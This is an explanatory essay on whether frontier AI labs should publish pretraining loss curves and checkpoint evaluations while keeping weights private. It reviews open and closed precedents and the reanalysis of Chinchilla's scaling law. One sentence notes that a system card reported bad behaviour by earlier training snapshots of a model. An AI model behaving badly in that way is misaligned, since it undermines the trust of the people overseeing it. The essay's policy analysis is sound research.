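# Should frontier AI labs publish pretraining losses and checkpoint evaluations while keeping model weights private?

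## What a training run records and what publishing it would mean

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns by repeatedly guessing the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing and computer code. During training, its developer records how good its guesses are, how much computing the run has used, and how well unfinished copies of the model do on tests. The companies with the strongest models, usually called frontier labs, have mostly kept these records to themselves. The question is whether they should publish the records while keeping the models private.

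Two releases in late 2026 drew attention to this question. On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). (Loss is the standard measure of how bad a model's guesses are.) Twelve days later Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's own figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), and remarked that labs rarely share such data. Both releases gave one number per model. Neither showed how the loss changed during a training run or included a set of test results for unfinished models.

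### How a run works

Amber, a small open model, is a convenient example because Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2023) published almost everything about its training in *LLM360*. Language models handle text as tokens, which are chunks about the size of a word or part of a word. Amber has a vocabulary of 32,000 distinct tokens, and its training text contained about 1.26 trillion tokens in total.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in its training text. As it learns, its weights change. These are the numbers that make up the model (6.7 billion of them in Amber's case), and anyone who has them can run it. At each step, the computers take in a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual next tokens, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Amber's batches each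 held 2,240 sequences of up to 2,048 tokens, or about 4.6 million tokens, which works out to roughly 274,000 steps for the whole run.

The size of the nudges depends on the learning rate, which developers change during the run according to a schedule. Amber's rate rose to a peak of 0.0003 over the first 2,000 steps, then fell smoothly to a tenth of that. Readers of the records need to know the schedule because loss usually drops further as the nudges shrink. A model halfway through a long run therefore tends to look worse than one that has finished a run half as long, even though both have seen the same amount of text.

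The developer periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, usually so that a hardware fault doesn't wipe out weeks of work. Researchers can also use checkpoints to study what happened during training, for instance when the loss suddenly jumped. Amber's developers divided the training text into 360 equal portions and released 360 checkpoints, about one for every 3.5 billion tokens.

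Post-training is everything that comes after pretraining, mainly fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards it for doing well at tasks. Kaplan describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models, among other things, to solve science problems, write code and act as helpful and honest assistants. The boundary between pretraining and post-training is not sharp. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), which documents an open model trained on AMD chips, lists "mid-training" and an extension to longer documents between pretraining proper and the first fine-tuning. So a lab that publishes a "final pretraining loss" also needs to say when in this sequence it measured the loss.

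### How to calculate the loss

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for each token to be predicted, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

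Here n is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token at that position, based on the tokens before it. The formula doesn't include the wrong tokens, which affect the result only because any probability the model assigns to them leaves less for the correct one.

Suppose a text has three tokens to predict, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The penalties are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, the loss, is about 0.77. The token with a probability of 0.25 accounts for 60% of the total penalty.

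Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, here about 2.15. This means the model's predictions were, on average, roughly as uncertain as a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens. OpenAI's chart uses the term "log-perplexity" for the loss and Anthropic's uses "loss". Another name for the same quantity is "cross-entropy".

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero. An untrained model starts near 10.4, the loss from giving each of Amber's 32,000 tokens equal probability. The loss then falls steeply at first and slowly later. Small differences late in a run still matter, because a drop of 0.1 means the typical probability of the correct token has risen by about a tenth.

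Pachocki calls a language model a compressor. An ideal coding scheme can store a token in −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave it, so better predictions produce a smaller file. The three tokens above would take 1 bit, 2 bits and about a third of a bit. The formula for the file's size is the same as the loss formula, except that the logarithm is base 2 and the terms are summed rather than averaged.

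A loss figure means little without knowing what text it was measured on and how the model splits text into tokens. A lab can measure loss on the text the model is learning from or on held-out data, which is text kept out of training so that the test is fair. Some kinds of text are also easier to predict than others. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token, so comparing the two requires a neutral unit such as bits per byte of text.

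Even on perfect data, loss describes only the model that pretraining produces. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it therefore misses at least half the picture. That is a good reason to ask for test results as well as loss.

### Six things a lab could publish

"Publishing training data" could mean publishing the text that a model learned from or the various kinds of measurements that its developer made during training.

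| Record | What it contains | Under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-model loss record | One final loss figure for each of a developer's successive models, plotted against date | Public |
| Within-run loss curve | The loss at many moments of a single run | Public |
| Checkpoint evaluations | Results of tests of skill, danger or behaviour on unfinished copies of the model | Public |
| The axes | The compute, number of tokens and model size that go with each loss figure | Disputed |
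| Checkpoint weights | The unfinished copies themselves | Private |
| Training corpus | The text and code that the model learned from | Private |

The top two rows are easy to mix up, partly because of the labs' own vocabulary. Kaplan calls Anthropic's chart a "pretraining loss curve", which to most engineers means a curve from a single run, but the chart compares different models. OpenAI's chart does too. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes one value for each of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Such a chart can show whether a company's models are improving faster than they used to, but not whether a particular run went smoothly. That requires a log of the run, like the one released with K2, an open model with 65 billion weights. According to *LLM360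 K2* (2025), the developers published the full training logs and a separate record of incidents, including sudden spikes in the loss and what the team did about them.

Checkpoint evaluations contain information that loss curves don't. When Liu and colleagues ran four standard tests on all 360 of Amber's checkpoints, scores on HellaSwag and ARC rose throughout. The score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell at first and then climbed, while the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, seemed to get worse as training went on. Frontier labs have the checkpoints they would need to run similar tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the safety document published with the model in April 2026, mentions that the company takes snapshots at various points during training. The results in the document come from the final snapshot, with a few exceptions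 such as some bad behaviour by earlier ones.

A lab can publish a loss curve and leave off the axes, but a falling curve with no units on the horizontal axis is nearly useless. If the axis gives dates, a reader can see the pace of improvement but not whether it came from better methods or more compute. Raschka welcomed OpenAI's chart and asked for the same plot against training FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model. Labs guard this number closely, and even developers who release their weights seldom report it in full. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) audited the documentation of 41 open releases and found that 37 met the standard for reporting the size of the training data, but only two met the standard for reporting the compute used in the final training run. A proposal to publish losses has to specify the horizontal axis, and much of the argument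 about competitive harm is about that choice.

Unlike the other records, checkpoint weights let outsiders run their own experiments. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied the order in which models pick up skills, using about 20 public checkpoints from each of several open models. If the developers had released only test scores, the researchers would have been limited to the tests the developers chose. But weights also let anyone run the model, strip out its safeguards or train it further, which is why the proposal keeps them private. It also keeps the training corpus private. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), one of the more open releases, offers every training dataset for download, while Anthropic describes the corpus for Claude Mythos Preview in essentially one sentence, as a proprietary mix of public web pages, other datasets and text that other models generated.

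Developers often release a model's weights without first disclosing much about how they trained it. In Islam and Zaman's audit, the 27 releases that came with open weights but little else met, on average, about 5 of 24 criteria for disclosing how pretraining was done, and none provided the training code. The proposal for frontier labs is the reverse: they would publish pretraining losses and checkpoint evaluations while keeping the weights private.

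### When, and to whom

A lab that agrees to publish could post figures during the run, after a fixed delay, or when the model launches. Publishing during the run gives outsiders time to react before anyone uses the model, but it also shows rivals work in progress. Waiting for launch is easier for the lab, but labs use models internally before they sell them. Anthropic had early indications during training that Claude Mythos Preview would be unusually capable, and it arranged a 24-hour internal review before letting staff use an early version widely on 24 February 2026. It published the model's system card six weeks later, on 7 April. It also decided not to make the model generally available, so a rule that tied publication to general release would not have required Anthropic to publish anything. A rule tied to the end of pretraining, or to first internal use, would have worked better here.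 Publishing before launch is at least possible, since OpenAI's loss chart includes an internal model alongside the released ones.

Labs would also have to choose whether to give the records to everyone, to vetted researchers under a confidentiality agreement, or to a regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) proposes that developers send safety-critical information to government bodies and to one another, with independent experts receiving the key parts and advising both. Something like this already happens case by case. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump in capability that came with Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic saying that human research had produced the gains it could identify, that the details were too sensitive to publish, and that external reviewers had received more of them. Anthropic may have shared loss figures in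 the same way. Mowshowitz quotes the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had no inside knowledge but strongly suspected that the unredacted version of a METR report on Anthropic contained loss figures before the company made its own public.

Confidential sharing protects a lab's secrets, but everyone else has to rely on the reviewers' judgement, and only people with access can catch a mistake. The lab could also share with different audiences at different times, for example by sending a regulator the loss curve during the run and publishing it a year later.

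## Precedents from open training efforts and from closed labs

Developers have published records of large training runs since at least 2020. Most also released the weights. A smaller group, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Bloomberg, published losses but kept the weights private, as frontier labs would under the proposal.

### Logbooks and live runs

In May 2022 Meta released OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights built to match OpenAI's GPT-3, along with the logbook its engineers kept during training. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) summarised the problems in *OPT*. Training took about two months on 992 graphics chips (GPUs). Hardware failures forced the team to restart the run manually at least 35 times and replace more than 100 machines. When the loss diverged, meaning that it started to climb and didn't come back down, the engineers returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered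 the learning rate and tried again. At one point they switched to a simpler optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights), but progress soon stalled and they switched back. The paper includes charts of the loss on held-out text and the learning rate the team actually used.

Meta let anyone download its OPT models with up to 66 billion weights and gave researchers the largest one on request. *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* cites publication guidelines from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST as reasons for releasing Meta's notes. Meta later wrote that it hoped the logbook would help newcomers to the field.

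The logbook revealed more than Meta may have intended. On the web page *OPT-175B*, Glenn Lockwood, who writes about supercomputing, used it to work out that Meta had rented the machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The logbook referred to the provider as "CSP" or "cloud", but it used many terms specific to Azure, and a companion logbook listed the same software tools with "azure" in their names. Lockwood also estimated that the job had been running only 52% to 59% of the time. There is no sign that either disclosure hurt Meta. A chart of loss against tokens would have revealed neither, though the stoppages would show if loss were plotted against calendar time.

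BigScience, a research collaboration led by the company Hugging Face, published its training records during the run. Its model, BLOOM, has 176 billion weights, and training began on 11 March 2022 on a French public supercomputer. The public log folder, *tr11-176B-logs* (2022), has uploads from that day, and BigScience was still adding to it on 2 July. BigScience also offered intermediate checkpoints during the run and gave an email address for questions. The public saw a fairly uneventful run, with one or two GPU failures a week and a single loss spike, from which the model quickly recovered. The worst problems had come earlier, in preliminary experiments that diverged and could not be recovered. The team suspected that their 16-bit number format couldn't hold large enough values, and switched to one with a wider range.

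Marin, a project that started at Stanford in 2024 and has since joined the non-profit Open Athena, publishes its large training runs and the forecasts it makes before them. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, call it an "open lab" that shares its experiments and logs along with the finished model. To make the forecast for its largest model, which has 535 billion weights, the team trained four much smaller models, fitted a curve to their losses and compute, and extended the curve to the full-sized run. According to *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, the small runs used about 1% of the final run's compute and exposed an instability that the team fixed before launch. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced the prediction as a score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures loss on many kinds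 of text.

*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026), published four days after pretraining ended on 5 November 2026, shows the loss at every logged step and marks where the team changed the data or moved to longer documents. Two earlier Marin runs had finished within 1% of their targets without a spike. Dial, who led the model's design, writes that a public forecast is meaningful only if the team tunes it carefully and picks an architecture likely to scale predictably. The evidence that the earlier runs were stable would not have applied to a very different design, so such a design needed a larger expected benefit to be worth using.

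Marin has also had a training run go badly while anyone could watch it live. Hall (2026) recalls in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that an earlier model with 32 billion weights began having loss spikes when the project had one full-time employee, and that it needed "much surgery" to finish. Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) nevertheless describes the finished model as the best open-source base model at its release. The project now has ten full-time staff.

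### Collections of checkpoints

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, designed its 2023 Pythia models for people who study training. There are 16 models, in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size has one version trained on the full corpus and one trained on the corpus with duplicate documents removed. Each model has 154 checkpoints: the untrained model, ten at steps doubling from 1 to 512, and 143 at intervals of 1,000 steps. The early checkpoints are close together because a model changes fastest at the start. Within each version of the corpus, all sizes saw the same text in the same order, so researchers comparing a small model with a large one can rule out the data as the cause of a difference.

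Researchers were still using Pythia more than three years later. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) draws on 27 of its checkpoints, along with dozens from two generations of OLMo, a model series from the non-profit Ai2. But old checkpoints become less useful as the field advances. Pythia's largest model does no better than chance on MMLU, as Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (2026) points out, so its checkpoints can't show how a model learns to pass that kind of exam.

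On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, its attempt at a modern replacement. It has five models with 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints across three stages of training. To test how predictable training is, Ai2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller models' benchmark averages, and the line came within 0.3 points of the largest model's score. The larger Olmo 3 models had come out a year earlier. Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, a post by a member of the team, lists the training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs among the materials released with them.

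Ai2 argues that closed labs waste much of what they learn. It estimates that exploratory work, rather than training the final model, accounts for 82% of the effort in some cases, and that other groups could skip many of those experiments if they could read the results. This is a good reason for a non-profit to share its results, but a company could see it as a reason to withhold them, since the savings would go to its competitors.

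The LLM360 project, which released Amber, has grown the most. *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six models from a university in Abu Dhabi, the largest with 375 billion weights. The release includes 380 checkpoints and the logs of 58 training runs. The largest model's final weights take up 758 gigabytes, so its 68 checkpoints would fill about 50 terabytes if they are all the same size. The loss curve and test scores for the same run would fit on an ordinary laptop.

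*K2-V2* (2025), the predecessor of *K2-Horizon*, shows why a loss curve needs notes to go with it. When engineers return to an earlier checkpoint after a spike, the curve can either include the abandoned stretch of training or skip it. *K2-V2* gives the loss curve without the abandoned stretches and separately counts all the spikes, including the ones that restarts erased. Most of the spikes came in the first 40% of training. The team let some narrow ones pass but went back after a cluster of wide ones. Readers who had only the curve would have thought the run was smoother than it was.

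Other open developers have released checkpoints more sparingly. Hugging Face published intermediate checkpoints of SmolLM3, a 2025 model with 3 billion weights. It later reported that after about a trillion tokens, tests showed the model doing worse than a smaller predecessor had at the same stage. The team traced the problem to a bug in how it had split the model across GPUs, and restarted training from scratch. *Apertus 1.5*, the Swiss release that makes all its data available, includes only the major intermediate checkpoints, and users must accept a usage policy before downloading them. In its *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, AMD promises checkpoints from each major stage of training. Even among the 14 reproducible releases in Islam and Zaman's audit, all of which provided their training code, only three met the standard for reporting how much of the corpus came from each subject area.

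### Open final weights without the checkpoints

Meta's LLaMA paper, from February 2023, contains almost exactly the records that labs would publish under this proposal. One chart plots the training loss of four models, with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, against the number of training tokens. Another plots their scores on six tests of trivia and common sense over the same runs. Meta didn't release the checkpoints behind either chart. Scores generally rose as the loss fell, except on two tests. On a test of social common sense, scores varied so much that Meta's researchers doubted the test was reliable. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, the two largest models did about equally well for most of training despite their different losses. Meta had meant to give the final weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them within days, which had nothing to do with the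 published charts.

In its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek gave the number of training tokens (14.8 trillion) and the GPU hours. It also said that the run had no loss spikes it couldn't recover from and never went back to an earlier checkpoint. The report includes loss curves only from smaller runs that compare two number formats. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, published the full loss curve for Kimi K2 in July 2025. It shows the loss at every step, without smoothing, and has no spikes across 15.5 trillion tokens.

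Moonshot had a good reason to publish its smooth loss curve, which was the company's best evidence that its new optimiser worked at scale. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on the Ling models, uses loss curves in a similar way, to show training before and after the team adopted a method for skipping updates that cause loss spikes. Companies are more likely to publish a curve when it makes their methods look good, so published curves probably look better than typical ones.

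### Labs that kept the weights private

OpenAI's 2020 GPT-3 paper is the best precedent from a lab that was clearly in the lead. It shows how the loss fell during training for models of several sizes and gives the compute and number of tokens used for each. The largest model had 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, using about 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. OpenAI never released the weights, but it sold access to the model and licensed it to Microsoft.

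Competitors used the GPT-3 paper. Zhang and colleagues wrote that Meta's OPT models largely followed GPT-3's architecture and hyperparameters (settings chosen before training, such as the batch size), partly to lower the risk of instability. OPT-175B roughly matched GPT-3 on ten of the standard tests that Meta ran. But Meta mainly copied the architecture and hyperparameters. If OpenAI had published the loss curves without the hyperparameters, Meta would have had a target but much less help in reaching it.

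DeepMind's Chinchilla paper of March 2022 is a more worrying case for a lab that wants to protect its lead, because the valuable finding came directly from losses. DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and used their losses to work out how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more data. It found that both should increase in proportion, which meant that most large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had seen. To test this, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which was four times larger and had used about the same compute.

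*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) notes that outsiders had no access to Chinchilla. The finding spread quickly anyway. The Chinchilla paper appeared midway through BLOOM's training, and BigScience decided as a result to train BLOOM on another 25 billion tokens. DeepMind had published charts without the underlying numbers, but outsiders later recovered many of the data points and refit the formula. Still, a set of 400 losses, each with its model size and token count, is far more informative than the curve of one run, and it effectively gives competitors the results of a research programme they didn't have to fund.

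Google's PaLM paper, published a week after Chinchilla's, reported that the loss of the largest version spiked about 20 times during training, an unflattering detail about a private model. To recover, the team went back roughly 100 steps and skipped the next few hundred batches of data.

By March 2023 OpenAI had become much more guarded. The GPT-4 report left out the model's size and architecture, the training compute and how the company had built the dataset, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. But it did include a loss. Before the run was far along, OpenAI had fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss, to smaller models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute:

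L(C) = a·Cᵇ + c

L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are constants fitted to the small models. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows, and c is the loss that would remain however much compute the lab used. OpenAI measured the loss on internal code that it had kept out of the training data, and GPT-4's final loss was very close to the prediction. OpenAI scaled the chart's horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, which lets readers see that the forecast worked but not how much compute GPT-4 used. Readers also have to take OpenAI's word for when it made the forecast, whereas Marin posts its forecasts publicly beforehand.

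Bloomberg, the financial data company, came closer to full publication in the same month. *BloombergGPT* (2023) shows the loss on both training text and held-out text throughout the training of a model with 50 billion weights. The held-out curve bends at step 7,200, when the team changed the batch size. After step 115,500 it went flat or rose, and the team tried several adjustments before giving up at step 146,000. An appendix, "Training Chronicles," also covers failed attempts. Bloomberg kept the weights private because an outsider might use them to extract the company's proprietary archive. It could be open about the training because its business depends on the data. The paper also calls the OPT and BLOOM records, among others, "crucial enablers" of the work, which is some of the best evidence that published logs help other developers, including commercial ones.

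A lab can publish detailed results while keeping model weights private. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports experiments whose code first appeared in Meta's public research repository. For 48 models of one type, the release includes the recipes, evaluation results and training curves but not the weights, which hadn't been cleared for release.

Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, published final losses for models at four levels of compute in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). On a private collection of code, the loss fell from 0.246 bits per byte for the smallest run to 0.194 for the largest. Magic put compute on the horizontal axis because it was claiming to need only about a fiftieth of the compute to match DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model. A company short of chips has an obvious interest in showing such a chart to investors and recruits. The post does not announce a release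 of the weights.

The figures OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 also come from private models, but like Magic's, they are final losses rather than training loss curves or checkpoint evaluations.

| Case | Records published | Timing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Loss curves, with compute, tokens and model sizes | After the run | Private |
| Chinchilla (2022) | Losses from more than 400 runs, mostly as charts | After the runs | Private |
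| PaLM (2022) | Account of loss spikes | After the run | Private |
| OPT-175B (2022) | Logbook and held-out loss curve | After the run | On request |
| BLOOM (2022) | Logs, loss curve and checkpoints | During the run | Open |
| LLaMA (2023) | Loss curves and test scores during training | After the run | Approved researchers |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Predicted and actual final loss | After the run | Private |
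| BloombergGPT (2023) | Loss curves and history of failures | After the run | Private |
| Pythia (2023) | 154 checkpoints for each of 16 models | After the runs | Open |
| Amber (2023) | 360 checkpoints with test scores | After the run | Open |
| OLMo series (2024–2026) | Logs, checkpoints and test scores | After the runs | Open |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Compute and a statement about stability | After the run | Open, final only |
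| Kimi K2 (2025) | Full loss curve | After the run | Open, final only |
| SmolLM3 (2025) | Checkpoints and an account of the run | After the run | Open |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Major checkpoints | After the run | Open, with a usage policy |
| K2-Horizon (2026) | Logs of 58 runs and 380 checkpoints | After the runs | Open |
| Marin 535B (2026) | Forecast, live logs and loss curve | Before and during the run | Open, by project policy |
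| *Physics of Language Models* (2026) | Training curves and evaluations for 48 runs | After the runs | Private |
| Magic (2026) | Final losses at four levels of compute | After the runs | No release announced |

### How far the precedents carry over

The open projects leave little doubt that publication is feasible. A team with one full-time engineer published during a troubled run. The projects are much weaker evidence of how publication would harm a company that sells the best model, because few of them had a competitive lead to protect. BLOOM ran on a public supercomputer, and a foundation donated the computing time for Marin's largest model. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts Marin's previous model nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. Meta's OPT copied a model that was two years old. *K2-Horizon* is a partial exception. Its largest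 model ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four recent open-weight rivals, but the project comes from a university and its developers give the whole model away.

There is also a selection effect, because the developers that publish are mostly those that have little to lose by it. Dial's reasoning about engineering risk helps explain why. A model meant to approach the frontier loses value gradually as its quality drops, whereas one meant to be customers' first choice is worth little unless it is the best. Similarly, if a published record helps a competitor improve by 2%, a project like Marin loses almost nothing, but a frontier lab could lose its place at the top.

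The commercial cases therefore deserve more weight, but their evidence is mixed. OpenAI published GPT-3's curves while it was ahead, then withheld most details of GPT-4, including its architecture, compute and data. This suggests that it came to see disclosure as a disadvantage. But it still published GPT-4's final loss, on a chart that omitted anything that would have revealed those details. That suggests OpenAI saw a loss figure alone as fairly harmless, at least for one model and after the run had finished.

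Other developers' use of these publications fits that reading. Meta used GPT-3's hyperparameters, BigScience used Chinchilla's advice about how much text to train on, and Bloomberg used other teams' troubleshooting notes. No competitor in the cases covered here visibly gained from the loss curve of a single run. This is only weak evidence that such a curve is safe to publish, because a company that learned something useful from a rival's curve would have no reason to announce it.

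The precedents for publishing checkpoint evaluations are even weaker. LLaMA's charts came from a large company, but they covered trivia and common sense. A lab might worry far more about revealing when in training a model became good at hacking. No leading lab has recently published a full loss curve plotted against compute, either. The nearest example is GPT-3, from 2020, when OpenAI had far fewer competitors with the money to act on what they read.

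## What outsiders can do with losses alone

Much of the scientific case for publication rests on the claim that researchers can learn a lot from a developer's numbers without having its model. Several groups have worked with little more than losses that someone else measured, which they sometimes had to read off a chart. Their work supports this claim well for questions about how loss depends on scale, but researchers have needed the weights to study what a model has memorised or how it will respond to further training.

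### The formula and a worked prediction

The scaling law that OpenAI fitted for GPT-4 had compute as its only input. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), used a version that separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text, since even a perfect reader can't always guess the next word. A/Nᵃ is the extra loss from using a finite model, and B/Dᵇ is the extra loss from training on finite text. Researchers fit the five constants (E, A, a, B and b) to the losses from many runs.

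Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, working at the research group Epoch AI, estimated that E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, a = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and b = 0.3658. For Chinchilla's 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the prediction is:

- penalty for model size: 482.01 / (70 × 10⁹)^0.3478 ≈ 0.0815
- penalty for amount of text: 2085.43 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.3658 ≈ 0.0752
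- predicted loss: 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 ≈ 1.974

About 92% of that loss is E, which scaling can't remove. More parameters or training text could have lowered DeepMind's loss by at most the remaining 0.157, so small errors in these constants matter.

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed compute budget. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer who wants 1% more text must make the model about 1% smaller. The extra text lowers the loss by about 1% of b × B/Dᵇ, and the smaller model raises it by about 1% of a × A/Nᵃ. The split is best when b × B/Dᵇ equals a × A/Nᵃ. For Chinchilla these are 0.0275 and 0.0283, so on these constants DeepMind's split of 20 tokens per weight was almost exactly right.

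### Rebuilding DeepMind's data from a chart

DeepMind published different constants from the ones above. Its estimates were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, a = 0.3392, B = 410.7 and b = 0.2849. They predict a loss of 1.921 for Chinchilla, only 0.053 lower than the prediction above, but they imply that Chinchilla should have been smaller and trained on more text, because the two quantities that should balance are now 0.0405 for text and 0.0289 for model size. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that DeepMind's constants imply about 70 tokens per weight. That was odd, because DeepMind had trained Chinchilla on 20 per weight, and two other methods in the same DeepMind paper also gave roughly 20.

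DeepMind had published the losses as coloured dots on a chart, so outsiders had to recover the numbers before they could rerun the calculation. Besiroglu and colleagues downloaded the paper and converted it to a graphics format that stores the position and colour of every dot. Each dot's position gave the model's size and training compute, from which they could calculate the number of tokens. For the loss, they matched the dot's colour to the chart's colour scale, which ran from 2 to 5 in 256 shades, so they could read each loss to within about 0.01. The axis for model size had no tick marks, so they had to assume that each label was centred on its value.

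They recovered 245 points and excluded five with unusually high losses, all from models trained on very little text for their size. Then they refitted the formula using DeepMind's method. The new constants fit 90% of the points better than the constants printed in DeepMind's paper did.

There were two faults. First, DeepMind's paper rounded b to 0.28, while a comment in the paper's source file gave 0.2849. Because D is so large, the rounding inflates the penalty for finite text by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Second, DeepMind's fitting program stopped too soon. A fitting program keeps adjusting the constants until further adjustments barely reduce the error, and DeepMind had averaged the error over all its runs instead of adding it up, which made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller. DeepMind's researchers confirmed this after the first version of the replication came out.

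The same fault explained why DeepMind's estimate was implausibly precise. DeepMind had put the exponent that governs how fast a model should grow with compute between 0.454 and 0.455, a range about 50 times narrower than the one Besiroglu and colleagues got. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so DeepMind would have needed about 600,000 runs to justify its range, and it had probably done fewer than 500.

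This is the best example of how losses can be useful without weights. Outsiders found the mistake without running any of DeepMind's models. But because DeepMind published a picture instead of a table, the correction took two years, and in the meantime other researchers used the faulty constants in theories of why scaling laws exist and in calculations of how to allocate compute. The reconstruction is also worse than the original data, since well over 100 runs are missing and an uncertainty of 0.01 is large when the whole penalty for finite text is 0.075. Nobody outside DeepMind knows why the five outliers did so badly. DeepMind could have avoided these problems by publishing a spreadsheet of about 400 rows.

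The practical damage was small because most developers followed the sound advice to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, used the recovered data to check that advice further. They noticed that DeepMind's listed model sizes didn't match its listed architectures. For all 50 models, a standard formula gave a number of weights that differed from the listed size, by as much as 15.2%. The ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

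They then deliberately introduced errors into the model sizes to test the result. Multiplying every size by the same factor left the exponent a essentially unchanged, because the constant A absorbed the difference. Adding the same number to every size moved a from 0.20 to 0.48 over the range they tried. A disclosure rule could therefore let a lab state its models' sizes or compute relative to one of its own models, as OpenAI did when it set GPT-4's compute to 1, and outsiders could still measure how steeply the loss falls. But they would be badly misled if the lab left some component out of every model's count.

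### Forecasting a run before it ends

The Chinchilla data are final losses. Loss curves recorded during training contain far more points, and Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2024), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation*, tested whether the extra points help. They collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families, including private models such as GPT-3 and Gopher. They sometimes copied values by hand when a paper had released no model and showed its losses only in a figure. For each family, they left out the largest model, fitted the formula to the others and checked how well it predicted the largest model's loss.

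Choshen and colleagues found that using losses from throughout training, except the very beginning, gave substantially better predictions than using only the end of each run. For some models, such as OPT and Pythia, discarding losses from the first 10 billion tokens cut the error from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. The researchers could also generally estimate a model's final loss from about the first third of its own run.

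They regard an error of about 4% as the best one can normally hope for, since two runs that differ only in their random starting point can differ by up to 3.5%. Even that error is large. For Chinchilla, 4% of the loss is 0.08, about as much as DeepMind would have gained, according to the formula, by making the model infinitely large. Outsiders could use a forecast like this to spot a run on course for an unusual result, but not to determine which of two closely matched good models was better.

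Still, forecasting is a reason to publish during a run instead of at launch, because outsiders could roughly predict the result with most of the training still to come. Choshen and colleagues end by asking the leaders of large training efforts to share losses and checkpoint evaluations "even in cases where model parameters themselves cannot be released", which is almost exactly the proposal for frontier labs.

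Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, found less benefit from intermediate losses. They fitted scaling laws with and without them on two sets of models and found that including them only sometimes made the result more stable, and that the effect depended on other choices in the analysis. Li and colleagues looked at how the fitted law changed and how close it came to Chinchilla's, whereas Choshen and colleagues checked predictions against a model they had held back. Choshen and colleagues' test is more relevant to someone who wants to forecast a run.

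Forecasts much further ahead are less reliable. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, ran the standard fitting procedure on four published sets of losses and searched for other constants that matched the known runs at least as well. They then extended all the curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run. The curves' estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Poor fitting caused some of this spread, since the standard procedure's error was between 2% and 180% above the lowest possible. Better fitting wouldn't remove all of it, because on artificial data, two curves that were both within 1% of the best fit still differed by a factor of 75.

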